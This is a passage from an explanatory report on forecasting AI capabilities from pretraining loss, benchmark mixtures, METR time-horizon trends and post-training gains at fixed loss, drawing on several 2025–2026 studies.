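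Developers already train small models to plan large runs, so they probably have some of these measurements. They also have a reason to keep the measurements private. Pachocki accepts that even OpenAI's single series gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Curves for each recipe would also show which changes had worked.

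## From loss to capability forecasts

A forecaster who knew the next model's loss exactly would still not know what the model could do, because the loss is an average over every token in a test set and a particular ability may affect only a few of those tokens.

### A skill used on one token in a thousand

Suppose 0.1% of the tokens in a test set require a certain skill, such as multiplying two numbers given earlier in the text. A model without the skill gives the correct token a probability of 1%, a loss of 4.6 nats, while a model with the skill gives it 90%, a loss of 0.1 nats. Mastering the skill therefore cuts the loss on those tokens by 4.5 nats, but the average loss over the whole test set by only 0.0045 nats.

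For a model with an average loss of 0.761 nats, which is GPT-6.2 Astra's loss on OpenAI's code, that is a fall of 0.6%. If the compute exponent is 0.05, 13% more compute would lower the loss by the same amount. So would making every correct token 0.45% more probable, without the model mastering anything new.

Abilities that need many correct tokens in a row are even harder to see in the average loss. Suppose a calculation takes ten tokens and one mistake spoils it. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time completes the calculation 35% of the time. At 99% per token, it succeeds 90% of the time. If these tokens again make up 0.1% of the test, this improvement lowers that average by about 0.0001 nats.

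The loss can also fall without much gain in ability. A model that learns the naming conventions of a codebase might cut the loss by 0.1 nats on 5% of the tokens. That would lower the average loss by 0.005 nats, slightly more than mastering multiplication did.

### A benchmark is also a mixture

Benchmarks measure abilities more directly, but a benchmark score is an average over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose the success rate on each task follows an S-shaped curve:

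success = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(z − m)))

Here z is the number of tenfold increases in compute since some starting point, and m is the value of z at which the model succeeds half the time. Easy tasks have m = −2, medium tasks have m = 0 and hard tasks have m = 2. The table shows how many percentage points the same models would gain on three benchmarks that mix these tasks differently.

| Benchmark | Gain from the first tenfold increase | Gain from the second |
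|---|---|---|
| 80% easy, 10% medium, 10% hard | 6 | 5 |
| 10% easy, 80% medium, 10% hard | 32 | 12 |
| 10% easy, 10% medium, 80% hard | 12 | 31 |

Progress across the same models seems to slow down on the mostly medium benchmark and speed up on the mostly hard one. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that current models fail but that they expect models to solve within a year or two. Scores on such a benchmark are likely to rise steeply and then level off, regardless of the overall rate of progress.

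Differences in difficulty between questions also distort the conversion from loss to accuracy. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, point out that accuracy depends on the average probability of a correct answer, whereas the loss averages the logarithm of that probability. Two questions with losses of 2 nats each have an average success rate of 14%. If the losses are 0.1 and 3.9, the average loss is still 2, but the average success rate is 46%. A formula fitted to the average loss on questions of mixed difficulty can therefore mispredict accuracy when the spread of losses changes.

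### How well loss predicts scores

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. They first predicted a model's loss L from its size and amount of training data. They then converted the loss into an error rate on question-answering and similar tasks:

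Err(L) = ε − k·e^(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ come from a fit to smaller models. In this formula, each further drop of 0.1 nats in the loss lowers the error rate by more than the one before. The table compares the forecasts for the largest model with its measured error rates. The differences are relative, so 10% means that a true error rate of 40% was forecast as 36% or 44%.

| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
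|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

The forecasts of the average were very accurate and took about a twentieth of the compute needed to train the large model. Forecasts for single tasks were much worse. Tasks that improve sooner than expected can offset others that improve later, so an average over tasks can be smooth for the same reason as an average over tokens.

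The accuracy of the average also depended on the choice of tasks and models. Gadre and colleagues kept only the 17 of 46 tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. This left out the tasks that small models could not yet do, which are the hardest to forecast. When they removed the largest of the six models used to fit the conversion formula, the error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%, so the original figure was partly luck.

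*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the same experiments and included all 46 tasks. It found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, performance worsened with scale, rose and fell, was very noisy, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

The two studies are compatible, because one is mainly about an average and the other is about individual tasks. The 39% figure also applies to fairly small models. A task with no trend below 7 billion parameters may be too hard for models of that size, and could improve predictably in larger ones.

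Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of validation text, which is used to measure loss, can reverse a comparison between training datasets. They compared models trained on C4 web text with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. At a given loss, the RedPajama models scored higher on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, when the validation text was C4, but the C4 models scored higher when the validation text was code in 100 programming languages. This is probably because C4 contains little code, so models trained on it predict code poorly relative to their ability in English.

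Small changes in the test can also matter. Gadre and colleagues found that scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell as scale increased. The scores followed a clean trend in a second set of experiments, which used a different number of answer choices, model design and prompts. The second set showed no trend on the reading test BoolQ, but its models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one.

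### Forecasting task by task

Xu and colleagues, who work at ByteDance, tried to improve forecasts by grouping questions that models learn at similar scales. They asked several small models each question 100 times and recorded how often each model was right. They then grouped questions with similar patterns of success and fitted a separate curve to each group:

accuracy = g + (1 − g)·e^(−a·C^(−b) − c)

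C is the training compute, g is the accuracy from guessing, a and b set how accuracy improves with compute, and c sets the group's highest possible accuracy. The researchers excluded groups that showed too little improvement or did not seem likely to reach a high enough accuracy, because these were unsuitable for extrapolation. They forecast the remaining groups and used a smooth curve to convert the result into a score for the whole benchmark.

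The forecasts for a model with 70 billion parameters were off by an average of 1.55 percentage points across eight benchmarks. This is good evidence for splitting a benchmark before extrapolating. But the last step assumes a stable relationship between the predictable and unpredictable questions, and one large model is a limited test of that assumption.

Xu and colleagues also give reasons not to rely on loss alone. On C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, smaller models could outperform larger ones with the same training loss. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models trained at a constant learning rate did better than models with the same loss whose learning rate shrank during training.

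Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, kept the individual token losses instead of averaging them. They trained a small network to predict a language model's future score on a task from its earlier scores and the probabilities it assigned to 256,000 validation tokens. The training data came from 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters on 24 data sets. They tested the network on other runs by giving it the first 20% of each run and having it predict the rest.

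Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve relating score to average loss. The curve had the advantage of using the true future loss instead of a forecast. The next table averages the errors on ten widely used benchmarks to show which information helped.

| Method and information | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
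| S-shaped curve with the true average loss | 3.6 |
| Network with earlier scores only | 2.1 |
| Network with earlier scores and average loss | 2.8 |
| Network with earlier scores and token probabilities | 1.8 |

Token probabilities improved the predictions, but adding the average loss made them worse. This supports Hu and colleagues' view that averaging discards useful information. However, most of the gain over the S-shaped curve came from the task's own earlier scores. The network also made its predictions within a single training run, over at most a fivefold increase in training, which is easier than forecasting a much larger model.

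### Trends in the length of tasks

Many forecasters extend a trend in capability over time, without using loss or compute. One such trend is in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

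The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, the trend line moves up or down but its slope stays the same. At the current growth rate, a 2.3-fold error would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by about four months.

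The slope could be biased if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, because their times would make those tasks look too short. METR would then underestimate the horizons of the best models and overestimate the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Uncertainty about the level can also make a forecast look wrong too soon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 forecast that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Less than two months later, METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 made that forecast look much too low. But the confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tasks had become too easy to separate the best models. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to the original forecast, although it had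 changed its set of tasks by then.

### Tasks that improve at different rates

A time horizon also depends on the kind of task. Earlier measurements with the same method gave similar horizons for software and mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for using a computer through its screen. If software and computer use both improve at the current software rate, computer use is about 19 to 24 months behind. If computer use improves more slowly, the gap will grow.

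METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings show improvement but don't provide a growth rate that forecasters could extend.

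Estimates of faster progress within companies have a similar limit. The doubling at Anthropic applies only to well-specified tasks, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of progress: METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index (which combines many benchmarks into a single score), an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2 (a set of unusual machine-learning problems). Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and tested how well they predicted the next six months.

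Progress had accelerated on every measure except WeirdML. On the other three, two straight lines fit best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The second line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Epoch AI gives index scores of 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 128 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

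On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for. But the WeirdML data covers only about a year before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone unnoticed. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so they are weak evidence that other abilities accelerated as much.

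### Fixing the commonest failures first

A steady exponential trend may seem surprising if models face many different obstacles. One simple explanation is that developers fix the commonest failures first. Suppose failures of type k occur at a rate of c·r^k per hour of work, with r below 1, so that each type is rarer than the one before by a constant factor. After developers have fixed the first s types, the total rate of the remaining failures is

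h = c·r^(s+1) / (1 − r)

If failures occur at a rate of h per hour, the chance of completing a T-hour task without one is e^(−hT). This chance is one half when T = 0.69/h, so the time horizon is inversely proportional to the failure rate. If each type of failure is r times as common as the last and each release fixes n more types, each release multiplies the failure rate by r^n and the horizon by 1/r^n. For example, if each type is 1% rarer than the last and each release fixes 20 types, the horizon grows by 22% per release and doubles after about three and a half releases.

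In this model, progress speeds up if developers fix more types of failure per release, or if the rarer types become rare more quickly. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, might help developers fix more types per release by correcting any failure that an automatic check can detect. That would explain why progress accelerated mainly on checkable tasks.

The result depends heavily on the assumed frequencies. If they follow a Zipf distribution, as skills do in the quantization model, the rate of the k-th type is proportional to k^(−(1+α)) and the horizon grows only as s^α. With α = 0.4, developers would have to fix 5.7 times as many types in total to double the horizon, and with a constant number of fixes per release it would grow more and more slowly. To keep the horizon growing tenfold each year, the total number of fixed types would have to grow about 300-fold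 each year. Such growth is plausible only if single improvements can remove whole families of failures.

The smooth trend alone cannot show which of these is right. That would require counting failures by type over several generations of models.

### More capability at the same loss

Forecasts that start from loss face another problem, which Kaplan raises: reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without lowering its pretraining loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's response to OpenAI, lists these losses on OpenAI's code alongside scores on a capability index used by Anthropic:

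| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show the same effect on a smaller scale. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

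Loss and capability also began improving faster at different times. Epoch AI links the faster growth in its index to the reasoning models that appeared in 2024. The faster improvement in OpenAI's loss that Cotra and Denain describe began only in early 2026. A forecaster watching only the loss would have missed the earlier acceleration in capability.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much capability grows when loss stays the same. The data covered 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity, which together accounted for 90% of the variance in the scores.

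At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so improvement at fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code or other material, so the choice of test text mattered less for these models than it did in the comparison by Lourie and colleagues.

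The estimate does not include the initial jump from ordinary to reasoning models, because every model in the sample was a reasoning model. Ivanov acknowledges that it may not apply to the leading closed models. If it did apply to them, forecasts that used today's relationship between loss and the index to predict scores two years ahead would be about 14 points too low, even if the loss were predicted perfectly.

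### A procedure for forecasters

Forecasters can allow for mixtures by predicting the parts of a score before combining them. They can first group tasks or tokens that improve at similar scales, then fit a curve to each group using models trained with one recipe. Xu and colleagues test this directly with their clustering method, and Hu and colleagues' network provides related evidence for single tasks. For repeated attempts at a problem, Kazdan and colleagues got better forecasts by fitting the distribution of success rates than by extending the average.

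The forecaster then extrapolates each group to the target scale and adds the results. For a loss, this means recalculating each component's share, since components that improve slowly make up more of what remains. For a benchmark, adding separate curves avoids extending a slope that is about to change. The mostly hard benchmark from the earlier example has 10% easy, 10% medium and 80% hard tasks. Its score starts at 16%, after rising 6 points over the last tenfold increase in compute. A straight line predicts 28% after a further hundredfold increase, but the sum of the three curves gives 60%. On the mostly medium benchmark, a straight line predicts an impossible 113%, while the sum gives 94%.

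Repeating the calculation with different evaluation weights is also useful, because the mix of tasks in a benchmark rarely matches the mix in the work the forecast is meant to describe. Lourie and colleagues found reversals showing that the choice of test can change a conclusion, but they did not turn the spread of results into a forecast interval.

A forecast of capability from loss must also allow for improvements in post-training. Ivanov's estimate of 4.8 to 9.0 index points a year is a possible starting point for open reasoning models. But it comes from a fit to existing models, and a new training method could produce a much larger jump, as happened between GPT-4o and o3.

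The interval must also allow for abilities that have not appeared yet. Suppose the hard tasks in the example show no measurable success at the starting point, so the forecaster has no curve for them. After a hundredfold increase in compute, the easy and medium tasks would contribute 89 points on the mostly medium benchmark and the hard tasks could add anything from 0 to 10, so the score would be between 89% and 99%. On the mostly hard benchmark, the range would be 20% to nearly 100%. Without other evidence about the hard tasks, the width of the range equals their weight in the benchmark.

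This last step has the least evidence. Xu and colleagues estimated scores on unpredictable questions from scores on predictable ones. This worked for their 70-billion-parameter model but could fail if hard questions depend on a different skill. Hu and colleagues used a network to produce intervals meant to contain 80% of outcomes, and the intervals contained 77.6%. But the network had seen scores from the first fifth of each run, including any early signs of improvement, so this result is little evidence that it could forecast abilities that only much larger models would acquire.
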